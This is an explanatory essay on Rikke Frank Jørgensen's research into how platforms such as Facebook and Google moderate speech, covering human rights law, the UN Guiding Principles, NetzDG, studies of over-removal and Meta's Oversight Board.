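# Rikke Frank Jørgensen on content moderation, freedom of expression and platform self-governance

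## Jørgensen's work and the human rights law behind it

Rikke Frank Jørgensen is a senior researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights who studies how digital technology affects human rights. Much of this work concerns content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, restrict or keep what its users post. Jørgensen's central claim is that a few companies now set the limits of public debate for billions of people through terms of service they write and enforce themselves, without the safeguards a state must observe when it restricts speech. Under international law, the treaty right to freedom of expression is a right against the state, so Facebook does not breach it by deleting a lawful post.

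Jørgensen came to the subject through policy work. According to the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Management* page, Jørgensen helped prepare the Danish government's first IT policy statements at the Ministry of IT and Research in the late 1990s, then coordinated civil society groups on human rights at the UN World Summit on the Information Society (2003–2005). Jørgensen has also sat on the Danish government's expert group on tech giants and became the institute's acting head of research in December 2023.

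Jørgensen developed the argument over several works, some with co-authors. Between 2016 and 2019 Jørgensen published studies of Google and Facebook that drew on interviews with staff. Jørgensen's *Human Rights and Private Actors in the Online Domain* (2018), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, covers the legal problem most fully. Jørgensen then edited the collection *Human Rights in the Age of Platforms* (2019). In an interview about the book, Jørgensen told APCNews that many scholars wrote about the power of platforms but few combined such studies with human rights law. Jørgensen and Zuleta's *Private Governance of Freedom of Expression on Social Media Platforms* (2020) examined EU policy and the attitudes of Danish Facebook users. Jørgensen and Akhtar's *Tech Giants, Freedom of Expression and Privacy* (2020), written for the institute, surveyed the law and its gaps. Jørgensen's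 *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Social Media Platforms* (2021), a short essay for Georgetown University, appeared the month after Twitter banned Donald Trump. Jørgensen's more recent writing, up to 2026, addresses the same concerns in the EU's laws on data and AI.

### Why the duties fall on states

The main global guarantee of free speech is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty with more than 170 member states. In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free speech similarly. Companies do not sign these treaties, and nobody can take a company to the European Court of Human Rights. In the Cambridge chapter, Jørgensen describes states as the "primary duty bearers" and the law as vertical, running between the state and the individual.

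Human rights law still affects companies indirectly, through the state. A state must refrain from violating people's rights, and it must also protect those rights against private parties. Lawyers call this duty to protect a positive obligation. For example, a factory owner has no treaty duty towards the workers, but the state must ensure that national labour law protects them, and the owner must obey that law. With speech, the state must not censor newspapers, and it must also maintain regulation that allows a free press to exist.

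How far a positive obligation extends depends on the circumstances, and there is little law on how it applies to platforms. According to Jørgensen and Akhtar, the European Court of Human Rights weighs the kind of expression at stake, how much it can contribute to public debate, how far the restriction goes, whether the speaker has somewhere else to speak, and how the speech affects other people's rights. These factors can support arguments for or against a state duty to intervene when Facebook removes a post. The user can publish it on another site, which counts against such a duty, but that site may reach hardly any of the same people, which counts in favour.

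When Jørgensen and Akhtar wrote in 2020, the Court had not explicitly considered how tech giants affect freedom of expression. Its first ruling on a platform's responsibility for illegal content, *Delfi AS v. Estonia*, concerned a news portal that had been too slow to take down an unlawful comment. The Court found that holding the portal responsible did not violate freedom of expression.

For the companies' own responsibility, the main text is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, at the end of six years' work by John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on the subject. They divide responsibility under three headings:

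- Protect: states must protect people against human rights abuses by businesses.
- Respect: companies should avoid harming human rights and deal with the harm they do cause.
- Remedy: people whom a business has harmed should be able to get redress, through courts and other public bodies and also through complaint procedures that companies run.

States' duties to protect human rights and to provide a remedy partly restate obligations that already bind them. Jørgensen stresses that the corporate responsibility to respect human rights is only soft law, a standard of expected conduct that is not based on a legal obligation.

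In practice, respecting human rights means due diligence. A company publishes a commitment, assesses how its business affects people's rights, changes its policies in response, tracks whether the changes work, and reports publicly on all this. Jørgensen and Akhtar use Facebook in Myanmar as their example. Facebook expanded there in 2014 and went from 2 million to 30 million users in three years, while the conflict between the military and the Rohingya minority escalated into ethnic cleansing. Messages that broke Facebook's rules often stayed up, partly because too few of its employees knew the language. Facebook did assess its part in the spread of hate speech. But because the Guiding Principles are not binding, no one could use them to make the company carry out such an assessment before it expanded.

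Critics have made this complaint about the Guiding Principles generally, adding that companies have been slow to adopt them. Jørgensen also reports the counterargument that binding law with penalties is not the only thing that works, since numerous empirical studies find that social factors inside and outside a company affect its behaviour. Her own difficulty with the framework is more specifically about platforms. Most discussion of business and human rights is about companies with employees and a surrounding community, but a platform also has users, possibly billions of them, whose ability to speak and find information depends on its decisions. Ruggie only briefly addressed whether a company with that much influence over democratic life should have extra duties, and he used prisons as the example. In the introduction to the 2019 book, Jørgensen therefore placed the platforms in "a gray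 zone between human rights law and corporate social responsibility".

### The three-part test

Freedom of expression is not absolute. Article 19(3) of the ICCPR lets a state restrict it under conditions that lawyers call the three-part test:

1. A law that is clear and accessible to everyone must provide for the restriction.
2. The restriction must pursue one of the aims that Article 19(3) lists: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
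3. The state must show that the restriction is necessary for that aim and is the least restrictive means of achieving it.

The law must be clear so that people can foresee the consequences of what they say and adjust their conduct. A statute that banned "harmful posts" without defining the term would fail this test, even if the government had good reasons for it. A restriction must also be necessary. Protecting someone's reputation is a legitimate aim, but shutting down a whole website over one defamatory comment would be very hard to defend as the least restrictive means.

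Jørgensen imagines a state-owned Twitter (the platform now called X) to show how much depends on who restricts speech. When the private company removes a post for violating its community standards, international human rights law does not come into play. A state that owned the platform would have to satisfy all three conditions to remove the same post, even though the user loses the same words and audience in both cases.

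Article 20(2) of the ICCPR also requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The UN convention against racial discrimination goes further and requires states to make it an offence to spread ideas based on racial superiority, although the committee that oversees it has said that states should reserve criminal punishment for serious cases. So a state can fail in its duties by allowing too much speech as well as by suppressing too much. Jørgensen's argument is therefore compatible with moderation, and a platform could not resolve her concerns by taking nothing down.

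### The contrast with privacy

Article 17 of the ICCPR protects privacy but, like the Covenant's protection of speech, binds only states. European lawmakers, however, have written data protection rules that apply directly to companies. The main one since May 2018 has been the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which sets the same basic duties for public authorities and private companies that handle personal data.

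The effect is visible in *Google Spain*, a case decided under the EU directive that preceded the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice held that people can, under certain conditions, require a search engine to remove links to information about them that is no longer relevant. Jørgensen points out that Google itself held this duty under Spanish data protection law. In 2018, Jørgensen found that neither the United States nor Europe had comparable rules to protect users' freedom of expression from possible harm by a major platform's moderation. Jørgensen wrote in the 2021 essay that companies still had no binding obligation to keep lawful content online. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has since changed this in part.

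The comparison matters because it makes the gap look like a legislative choice. Nothing in the structure of human rights law stopped Europe from binding companies on privacy, so nothing in that structure need stop it on speech. (The line between states and private parties is not watertight in EU law anyway. The Court of Justice has let people rely directly on some rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights against private parties, among them the ban on discrimination. Jørgensen and Akhtar nevertheless read the Charter's article on expression as binding only states.)

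Data protection is an imperfect model, however. Jørgensen concedes that ten years of experience had shown how hard it is to hold internet companies to existing rules. *Google Spain* also poses a problem for freedom of expression, because it can require a search engine to remove links even to lawful pages. Enforcing one person's right can then reduce what everyone else can find. European law in these years gave companies several reasons to remove material but no duty to leave lawful material up.

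### Four ways to lose one post

Suppose a Danish Facebook user writes an angry comment about a religious minority. The comment comes close to what Denmark's penal code forbids as racist speech, but it is not clearly illegal. It can disappear in at least four ways, and the user will often not know which one happened. Jørgensen and Akhtar distinguish them by how clearly the state is accountable for the result.

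The simplest case is a specific order, in which a court finds a comment illegal and tells Facebook to remove it. The state makes the judgment and must ensure that the order respects freedom of expression, while Facebook only carries it out. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*, the EU's Court of Justice extended this category somewhat by allowing states to order the removal of posts with "an equivalent meaning" to one already found illegal, provided that Facebook does not have to assess them independently. The Court did not say what counts as independent assessment, which is a problem because deciding whether two differently worded insults mean the same thing looks a lot like an independent assessment.

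In the same example without a court, another user reports the comment, and a general law makes Facebook liable if it learns of illegal material and leaves it up. The EU's Directive on electronic commerce contained a rule of this kind, known as notice and takedown, which the Digital Services Act has since taken over. Germany's Network Enforcement Law (NetzDG) went further, adding short deadlines and substantial penalties. The state still makes the law, but Facebook decides whether the comment is illegal. Jørgensen observes that a court might spend weeks or months on such a case, while the companies must decide thousands within hours. Leaving the comment up may bring a fine, whereas deleting it carries little risk for the company, even if the comment was lawful. The likely result is over-removal, the deletion of lawful content. Jørgensen holds the state responsible for protecting expression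 when it requires private companies to make these judgments, and thinks that laws like NetzDG had not met that responsibility. Jørgensen and Akhtar want the state at least to supervise how companies make them.

The European Commission has agreed a voluntary code of conduct on hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. If Facebook deletes the Danish comment to honour a code like this, not even a general law has required the deletion, and Jørgensen and Akhtar doubt that such agreements can meet the demand for a clear legal basis. Yet the company is acting because public authorities asked it to, and they call it unclear whether the state is still responsible. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes treats a company's act as the state's own, but the cases Jørgensen describes involve companies that the state owns or controls, or that perform public functions under contract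 or after privatization. A voluntary code does not fit either description well. Jørgensen and Zuleta argue that a broad range of EU policy initiatives encourages and legitimizes private governance of speech.

General duties and voluntary agreements are both forms of delegated removal, in which a state gets companies to judge and remove unlawful content on its behalf. Jørgensen and Akhtar see a danger that the state also delegates its responsibility for free expression.

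Finally, Facebook may delete the comment under its own community standards without asking whether it is legal. Jørgensen and Akhtar describe such limits as commercially defined, as opposed to limits that follow human rights standards. On paper, no state has ordered, required or requested the deletion, but a company under official pressure can tighten its own rules, and the deletions that follow then look entirely private. Where the decision really is the company's own, the state is involved only through its positive obligation to protect speech against private parties. Jørgensen and Akhtar's list of unresolved questions includes whether that obligation requires a state to regulate how tech giants treat lawful posts.

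## Terms of service as private regulation of speech

A platform's terms of service and community standards apply whether or not the law forbids a post. Jørgensen argues, roughly, that public debate has moved onto a few private platforms, whose owners remove speech that the law permits and have no obligation to put their rules through the three-part test. Users cannot easily leave, she argues, because the platforms have become part of the infrastructure of social life. She concludes that a voluntary promise to respect human rights gives too little protection.

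### The argument step by step

US law protects speech most strongly in streets and parks, where officials can restrict it because of its message only in exceptional cases. Owners of private property are much freer to decide what people may say there. Jørgensen wrote in the 2018 Cambridge chapter that "there are no public streets on the Internet", since nearly everyone who argues or campaigns online does so on company property. People have always debated in privately owned venues too, such as coffeehouses and newspapers, but the commercial press used to operate alongside party papers, subsidised media, civic associations and pamphleteers, as Jørgensen points out in the conference paper *Negotiating boundaries*. Platforms also have much larger audiences. The New York Times website had about 31 million visitors a month in 2013, while YouTube had a billion in 2014.

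The companies' rules go well beyond the law. When Jørgensen studied them, Facebook banned pseudonyms, and both Facebook and YouTube restricted nudity and some graphic images. A Google employee told Jørgensen that the company did not want bomb-making material on its services, although US law protects it as speech. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields companies that remove such material. European law leaves them similar freedom. According to *Media freedom in the age of online platforms*, it forces platforms to act against illegal content but also lets them write and enforce private speech codes for users. The reasons for the stricter rules are partly commercial. Facebook admits users as young as 13, and a company that sells advertising wants as many people as possible to feel comfortable.

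International law does not oblige a company to justify these rules as a state would have to. A user who dislikes them can leave, and Google and Facebook staff stressed that people who leave can take their data with them. In *Rights Talk*, a chapter of the 2019 book, Jørgensen answers that the big platforms work like a telephone network or a railway, which people take for granted until it fails. Users have spent years building profiles and relationships that exist nowhere else. Someone who closes a Facebook account can download their photos but can't transfer their network of friends. This part of the argument has the least evidence behind it, because Jørgensen takes it from other scholars' work on infrastructure and does not measure what users lose by leaving.

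### What staff at Google and Facebook said

Whether voluntary commitments are enough depends on what companies do with them. Jørgensen's main evidence comes from interviews in 2015 and 2016 with 21 current and former employees, 13 from Google and 8 from Facebook. Most worked on policy, while others were legal or technical staff or dealt with content removal. Jørgensen also used 20 public talks and testimonies, mostly by founders and senior staff. This evidence describes the companies as they were a decade ago.

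Jørgensen asked interviewees what threatened human rights on their services, and all of them named governments that blocked services, demanded user data or tried to gain control over the platforms. Nobody mentioned the company's enforcement of its own rules. One Facebook employee accepted that removing posts affects the scope of expression, but said "we don't consider ourselves to be deciding on freedom of expression" and described the removals as decisions about a product.

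The companies handled government requests and user reports differently. When a government wanted something removed, staff checked whether the request came from a legitimate authority, had a valid legal basis and was proportionate, then recorded it in a transparency report. When a user reported a post, reviewers checked it against the company's rules, which rested on ideas such as safety and community expectations. Only the government request received something close to a human rights review, even if both concerned the same post. Facebook received over a million user reports a day, and government requests accounted for only a small minority of removals.

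These reports, known as flags, helped to set the limits of speech in practice. The companies wrote the rules but relied on users to find posts that broke them, so a rule had most effect on posts that somebody disliked enough to report. *Negotiating boundaries* compares this to a global neighbourhood watch. Freedom of expression exists largely to protect speech that other people dislike, but a group with many hostile readers could expect more reviews than a group with none, even if both posted the same kind of material. Jørgensen cites a survey by the project Onlinecensorship.org that collected 161 user reports of removals, 127 of them about Facebook, and found little transparency about the decisions or how to appeal. Because users volunteered these reports, they cannot show how often Facebook removed posts wrongly or which users were most affected.

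Staff thought about privacy in much the same way. They took it to mean a user's control over what other users could see, and saw government requests for data as a threat to it. None connected privacy with limits on how much data the company itself collected. Jørgensen distinguishes privacy from freedom of expression because collecting less data would cut directly into revenue, whereas the pressure to remove posts comes from several sources, including governments and unclear liability rules.

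The study has real limits. The companies did not allow Jørgensen to record conversations, treated their internal procedures as confidential, and mostly gave answers that matched their published policies. It therefore shows how employees described their work, and says little about how moderators decided cases or how much lawful speech they deleted. A guarded answer to an outside researcher also does not prove that nobody raised the issue internally. On the other hand, Jørgensen sought out staff with responsibility for human rights, who should have been the likeliest to mention the company's own rules. (They may also have named governments because dealing with governments was their job.)

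### Voluntary commitments, then and since

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), the industry's own human rights body, had the same gap. Internet companies, civil society groups, investors and academics launched it in 2008 after two scandals in China. Yahoo had given the authorities information that led to a journalist's imprisonment, and Google had launched a censored search engine. Both scandals involved a government, and the GNI's standards also focused on governments. Members, including Google from the start and Facebook from 2013, undertook to resist illegitimate state requests for data or removals, but the GNI set no comparable benchmarks for how they enforced their own terms of service. A company could therefore meet the GNI's standards while most of its removals fell outside them. Jørgensen also reports complaints that the GNI's assessments were not independent enough and that it offered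 users no remedy.

Better evidence for the gap comes from Ranking Digital Rights, an index that the GNI's co-founder Rebecca MacKinnon launched in 2015. It rates companies on what they publish, so it does not depend on what employees choose to tell a researcher. *Rights Talk* recounts that the 2017 and 2018 editions found that Google had committed to assessing human rights risks when it entered new markets, but found no evidence that it assessed the risks of enforcing its terms of service. Google had reported removing 92 million YouTube videos for violations in 2015. Removals on that scale warrant the kind of assessment described in the UN Guiding Principles.

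The companies have since promised more. By 2018 the index recorded a stronger commitment from Facebook to regular human rights impact assessments. *Digital Constitutionalism*, by Celeste and colleagues, cites the Corporate Human Rights Policy that Facebook adopted in 2021, which commits the company to the Guiding Principles. This written commitment goes well beyond what staff had described to Jørgensen.

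In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful speech and use less automated enforcement against minor violations. Users may now, for example, call gay or transgender people mentally ill. In April Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of its moderation decisions, criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and without telling the public what human rights assessment, if any, it had made beforehand. YouTube also dropped rules on COVID-19 and elections. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, said it would give creators banned under those rules a chance to return, although the law on what they had said had not changed since the bans.

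These reversals leave more lawful speech online, which is awkward for a simple version of Jørgensen's argument. But her argument also concerns who decides and under what constraints. Meta did not renounce its 2021 policy when it changed the rules, though there is little sign that the policy constrained the decision. Meta changed the rules for billions of people without showing that it had done what the policy promised, and no user could hold it to that promise. It could tighten the rules again just as quickly.

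### The nudity rule

At the time of Jørgensen's interviews, Facebook said it restricted nudity because "some audiences within our global community may be sensitive" to it, particularly because of their cultural background or age. In 2016, Facebook removed *The Terror of War*, the 1972 news photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, from the page of a Norwegian news editor. *Moderating the Public Sphere*, York and Zuckerman's chapter in the same 2019 book, recounts how the outcry led the company to change its policy.

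To ban nudity, the state would need a clear and accessible law. "Nudity" is a clearer word than "harmful", but a newspaper editor still could not tell from it whether the ban covers a war photograph or a painting. Keeping the detailed criteria secret would add to the uncertainty, and *But Facebook's Not a Country* describes platforms as doing this.

The rule would also need a legitimate aim, and the stated reason, the sensitivity of some audiences, is not one of the aims listed in Article 19(3) of the ICCPR. Public morals come closest, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty, has said that restrictions on moral grounds must not rest on a single tradition alone. A worldwide ban that follows the most easily offended culture would be hard to justify under this standard. The reference to age is more promising, since protecting children can count as protecting the rights of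 others.

Even so, the ban would probably fail the necessity test. A state that wanted to protect children could put the picture behind an age limit, and a warning screen would deal with most adults' objections. YouTube already age-restricted some videos that broke none of its rules. Deleting a famous news photograph for every adult in the world is far from the least restrictive option. A ban on intimate pictures shared without consent would be much more likely to pass, because it protects an identifiable person's privacy and a warning screen would not undo the harm.

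The legal scholar Rachel Griffin (2023) argues in *Rethinking rights in social media governance* that companies could defend bans on sexual content as proportionate more easily than states could, by pointing to child safety and to their business interest in a wide audience. A state has no such business interest, and Article 19(3) does not mention one. EU law, however, does recognise a company's freedom to conduct a business. In cases about copyright filtering, the EU's Court of Justice placed that freedom on the same side as users' rights, against the rights of copyright owners. A company defending its nudity rule would instead be using that freedom against users. Whether the rule passes the three-part test may therefore depend on whether a company can count its own commercial freedom among the "rights of others". Anyone who wants platforms to apply the test has to settle this question, because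 the test was written with only states in mind.

### May a company set its own house rules?

The *Handbook of media and communication governance* (2024) says that platforms' rules lack the character of law and often rest on contracts that people are free to enter or refuse. On this view, Facebook is enforcing an agreement when it deletes a user's post, not censoring the user.

Jørgensen's reply depends on how much a user would lose by leaving. The freedom to refuse a contract means little to someone who would lose most of their audience by refusing. *Private Censorship and Structural Dominance* similarly criticises liberal theories of free speech for focusing almost entirely on the state while private platforms shape the conditions in which people speak. This argument, if right, applies only to dominant platforms. A forum for Danish beekeepers can ban politics without harming public debate.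 Jørgensen draws on the law scholar Emily Laidlaw, who argues that a company's responsibilities should grow with its influence on democratic life. However, Laidlaw places Facebook a step below internet providers and major search engines because people can use the internet without it.

The remedy also carries a risk, because a law that tells platforms what they must keep or remove is itself an exercise of state power over speech. *What we can and cannot expect from the exercise of public functions* stresses the fundamental differences between private and state actors, and argues that any such law must pass the three-part test. Jørgensen can accept this position, since she too places the legal duty on the state, but it rules out treating Facebook as if it were a government.

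### Does lawful abuse silence people?

If platforms left up everything the law allows, some people would stop speaking. The best evidence for this comes from Jørgensen's institute. *Demokratisk deltagelse på Facebook* (Zuleta and Laursen, 2019), a report to which Jørgensen contributed, presents an April 2018 YouGov survey of 2,305 Danish adults who had written comments on Facebook. Of these users, 59% said the tone often or sometimes kept them from commenting in a debate. Only 28% agreed that Facebook's ability to remove content was a threat to freedom of expression.

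Among the 1,042 respondents who took part in debates about politics and society, 66% of women and 51% of men held back because of the tone, as did 71% of those under 30. They also worried more about removals than other users did, with 36% seeing Facebook's power as a threat, compared with 22% of the others. Zuleta and Laursen suggest that people who debate a lot have more reason to fear losing a post.

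One figure records what people say they do and the other whether they agree with a general statement, so the two don't show that abuse silences twice as many people as moderation does. Users may also underestimate removals, because they see insults but rarely see what a platform has deleted. The survey did not test whether stricter moderation would bring anyone back, or establish whether people who fell silent on Facebook spoke up elsewhere. The problem extends beyond Facebook. In the Danish Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of expression in Denmark* (2020), 70% of respondents agreed that some things make people avoid public debate in social and traditional media.

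Still, the objection is serious. Part of the answer is that Jørgensen does not want platforms to host everything, and threats, for example, are already illegal in Denmark. Jørgensen and Zuleta ask how Facebook balances different human rights. They object that a private company does this without human rights safeguards, and look to recommendations from the UN human rights system for ways to address this.

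This does not cover ordinary rudeness, which is lawful and probably explains much of the 59%. Facebook could delete it only under rules stricter than the law, and the three-part test gives little support for a general ban on rudeness. The institute called for better enforcement against clearly unlawful content, clearer rules for debate on news media's Facebook pages, and public education about online behaviour, but not for such a ban. These proposals are sensible, though they may not do much for a young woman who stays out of debates because of nasty but legal replies. Tools that let her hide replies would restrict other people's speech less than deletion, although everyone else would still see the replies.

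### What individual rights miss

Griffin instead objects to using human rights as the main standard for platforms. Again using the example of bans on sexual content, Griffin argues that platforms enforce them disproportionately against LGBTQ+ users, partly because of biased software and partly because human moderators are more likely to see queer sexuality as "adult". A user whose picture complied with the rules can appeal, but cannot use the appeal to challenge the rule, the software or the assumption that all social media should be safe for children. A ban on one site may hardly affect anyone, but the same ban on nearly every large site can suppress a subculture and make sexual health advice harder to find.

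Rights also give the most help to the people best placed to use them. In Germany, where courts interpret platforms' terms in light of constitutional rights, some users have successfully sued over arbitrary removals. Griffin cites an analysis of these cases that found most involved right-wing men whose posts platforms had removed as hate speech. Some or all of them may have deserved to win, but they are a narrow group to benefit from a protection meant for everyone.

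Griffin argues that talk of human rights can make corporate power look legitimate. Such talk implies that a few companies may properly control online debate as long as they improve their procedures, and it draws attention away from advertising and market concentration. Jørgensen's interviews lend this some support. Staff at Google and Facebook spoke fluently about free expression, but this did not lead any of them to question their employers' own rules.

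A defender of Jørgensen can answer that human rights law covers more than individual complaints. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should assess the effects of a whole practice, such as using a biased filter, and the state's positive obligation can justify regulating an entire industry. The Digital Services Act has moved in this direction by requiring platforms to have regard to fundamental rights when they enforce their terms. Griffin considers such duties too vague to achieve much. Almost any moderation decision affects several competing rights, and the company is the first to explain how it balanced them, so it may describe in the language of rights what it would have done anyway.

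Jørgensen and Griffin disagree less than it first appears. Both criticise the platforms' business model, and Griffin does not want to abandon rights, which are too firmly established in EU law for critics to avoid. Griffin would use rights pragmatically while building a more openly political case about who owns the platforms and whose interests they serve.

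## Opaque decisions, due process and the Oversight Board

To challenge a removal, a user has to know that it happened, which rule the platform applied and where to complain. When Jørgensen interviewed Google and Facebook staff, users often lacked some or all of this information. She concluded in *Negotiating boundaries* that the companies enforced their content policies in a "highly invisible way".

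A user who does not know whether a platform removed a post because it was illegal or because it broke the platform's rules cannot tell whether to argue about the law or the terms of service. Jørgensen and Akhtar point out that if software removed the post without human review, the company itself may not know why.

*Unfriending Censorship* (Anderson, Stender et al., 2016) reports the results of the Onlinecensorship.org survey that Jørgensen cites. Only four of the users behind the 161 reports got their post or account back, and almost fifty received no reply when they complained. One man ran a page of nude paintings by artists such as Picasso, which Facebook's rules allowed. Facebook deleted the page, rejected his appeal within two days and never told him why. In another sixteen cases, Facebook suspended an account because it doubted the user's name. Six of these users did not appeal, including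 three who did not know they could.

Users volunteered these reports, so four successes out of 161 can't be used to estimate a success rate. But the survey's finding about who could appeal does not depend on the sample. Facebook and Instagram at that time accepted appeals only from people who had lost a whole profile or page, so someone who lost a single photograph had no official way to contest its removal.

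### Judging a post and enforcing a judgment

The lack of explanation is more serious when a company is deciding what the law forbids, since that is normally a court's job. Germany's NetzDG, passed in 2017, required large platforms to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Fines could reach €50 million. Jørgensen calls the aim understandable. Her objection is that the companies made these decisions without the independent judicial review, oversight and complaint mechanisms that a state would have to provide. (The pressure to delete was somewhat weaker than the size of the fines suggests, because they were for systematic failures and not for single mistakes. The EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced the law.)

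Jørgensen and Akhtar use the *Glawischnig-Piesczek* case to distinguish between judging whether content is illegal and enforcing that judgment. The Austrian courts had already found an insulting comment about a politician unlawful, so Facebook only had to enforce their judgment by finding other copies. Under NetzDG, Facebook both judged posts and removed them. Jørgensen and Akhtar accept that a state may require companies to enforce the law in this way, and are mostly concerned about cases where the company decides for itself whether something is illegal.

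The distinction works well for exact copies but less well for the equivalent posts that the ruling also covers. The Court said Facebook could find these with automated search tools and so would not have to assess each one. But a tool that recognises the insult may also pick up a news article that quotes it, and someone then has to tell the two apart. Jørgensen and Akhtar note that the Court did not consider the human rights problems that such tools raise.

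### Do companies remove too much?

If Jørgensen is right about the incentives, much of what platforms delete should be lawful. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free speech, tried to check this directly in *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). Its researchers followed 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels run by media outlets and politicians in France, Germany and Sweden, for two weeks per country in the summer of 2023. They collected comments every eight to ten minutes and found that 43,497 of about 1.28 million later disappeared. Legal experts from each country then assessed samples of 811 to 1,000 deleted comments per platform and country.

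| Pages and channels | Share of all comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The researchers could not tell who had deleted a comment, so these figures support Jørgensen less strongly than they appear to. The platform, the page owner or the commenter might have deleted it, the commenter perhaps to correct a typo. "Lawful" also includes spam, which made up 29.5% of the deleted comments on the Swedish Facebook pages, but in every sample more than half of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion.

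A platform that deletes a lawful comment may also be applying its own stricter rules rather than trying to avoid a fine. To show that liability causes over-removal, a study would have to find more over-removal where liability is greater. The Future of Free Speech suggests that NetzDG may explain the German results, and the YouTube figures fit this explanation. The Facebook figures fit it poorly, because German pages lost only about half the share of comments that French pages did, although NetzDG applied to Facebook too. An earlier study of five Danish media pages, by the think tank Justitia and two partners, found that only 1.1% of removed comments were illegal, although Denmark had no law like NetzDG.

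Comparisons between the countries are weak. The French data cover the riots after police killed 17-year-old Nahel Merzouk, and several large Swedish outlets had closed their YouTube comments, so smaller channels took their place. The pages were also chosen for their size and do not represent each country's social media.

The think tank concludes that over-removal may be a bigger problem than the failure to remove illegal content. Its method cannot support this comparison, because the experts assessed only deleted comments and never checked how many illegal ones stayed up. The study does show that at most one in eight of the comments deleted from these pages was illegal. Jørgensen's explanation for the other deletions is plausible but unproven. Testing it properly would require the platforms' records of who removed each comment and why.

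### Notice, reasons and a chance to object

The Danish Institute for Human Rights has recommended that any complaints system should, at a minimum, require a platform to tell users when it removes or blocks their content, explain the basis for the decision and let them object within a reasonable period. Jørgensen and Akhtar connect this to the right to an effective remedy, which the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter guarantee. In practice, though, users do not have the same procedural rights when a company removes their post as when the state does.

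This is a modest demand, since it does not tell a company which posts to keep. Even people who disagree completely about nudity or hate speech could support it. In the case of the deleted art page, Facebook would have had to name its nudity rule, and the owner could have replied that the rule made an exception for paintings, which might well have saved the page. But the demand does not address Griffin's objection that an appeal leaves the rule itself in place.

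The company would also still be reviewing its own decision, which strengthens the case for the state supervision that Jørgensen and Akhtar want when companies decide what is illegal. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression goes further and wants public institutions to decide complex legal questions, because companies may lack due process and have mainly economic motives.

Users report too many posts for courts to decide every such case before a platform acts. Supervision is a reasonable compromise, because a platform can act quickly while a public body checks whether it is applying the law correctly. But a government could use the supervisor to press for removals it could not lawfully order, so the supervisor would need to be independent and to look for wrongful deletions as seriously as for illegal posts left online.

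### Facebook's Oversight Board

Facebook responded to criticism of its unreviewable decisions by creating its own review body. Mark Zuckerberg suggested a "Supreme Court" for the platform in 2018, and the Oversight Board began work in the autumn of 2020. Meta finances the Board through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take back money already committed. The first draft of the Board's charter referred only to Facebook's standards and values. After a consultation in which civil society groups pressed for human rights law, the final version added human rights norms on free expression.

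Users can apply to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board picks which cases to hear and publishes its reasons. Meta must carry out the Board's decision on the post unless doing so could break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, which Meta may refuse but has 60 days to respond to.

Jørgensen and Akhtar described the Board in 2020, when it had barely started. They reported others' criticism that it resembled a private tribunal, with no link to the state and therefore none of the basic procedural duties of other quasi-judicial bodies. They also reported the view that it could become one of the world's most powerful enforcers of free expression.

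Some of their description is now out of date. They wrote that the Board would have 40 members and would consider only content that Facebook had removed. It now has 21 members, and since April 2021 users have also been able to challenge decisions to leave content up. In its 2026 decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board overturned Meta's choice to leave up a deepfake of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. The Board can also require warning screens, and in 2026 it began a pilot to review account bans. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026), the Board found that one ban raised "serious questions" about due process in how Meta deactivates accounts.

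The best evidence for the Board is the changes it has persuaded Meta to make. Since 2024, Meta has told users which specific policy their post allegedly broke, which is close to what the Danish institute wanted. It also now tells users when it has removed a post at a government's request. The Board also objected to Meta treating the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", as praise whenever it appeared near the name of a person or group Meta had designated as dangerous. The word had led to more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule, the number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. These examples come from *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its own first five years, so they are naturally favourable.

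In the same review, the Board reports that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. The Oversight Board's home page gives a different figure, with 60% of more than 250 recommendations "implemented or in progress". The two are hard to reconcile, because the lower figure includes unfinished work. Both percentages also give an extra paragraph on a website the same weight as a major change of policy. Some of the recommendations Meta has refused are important. After Meta wrongly removed posts on both sides of the abortion debate, the Board asked it to publish regular data on how accurately it enforced its rules on violence and incitement. Meta has not provided this data, so outsiders can't tell whether the mistakes were isolated.

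The Board's most obvious limit is how few cases it decides. In its early years it issued between 12 and 16 decisions a year. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules. For almost all individual users, the Board is therefore not a realistic remedy.

The legal scholars Helfer and Land accept this in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, but argue that critics are wrong to compare the Board with a national court, which works within an established legal system that can enforce its rulings. They compare it instead with international human rights tribunals, such as the European Court of Human Rights, which also have limited powers, far more cases than they can handle and a continuing dependence on the states that created them. In their view, the Board matters mainly because it presses Meta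 to improve its procedures and works out how rules written for states apply to companies. Even its narrow powers may help, since a body that begins cautiously can gradually extend its authority.

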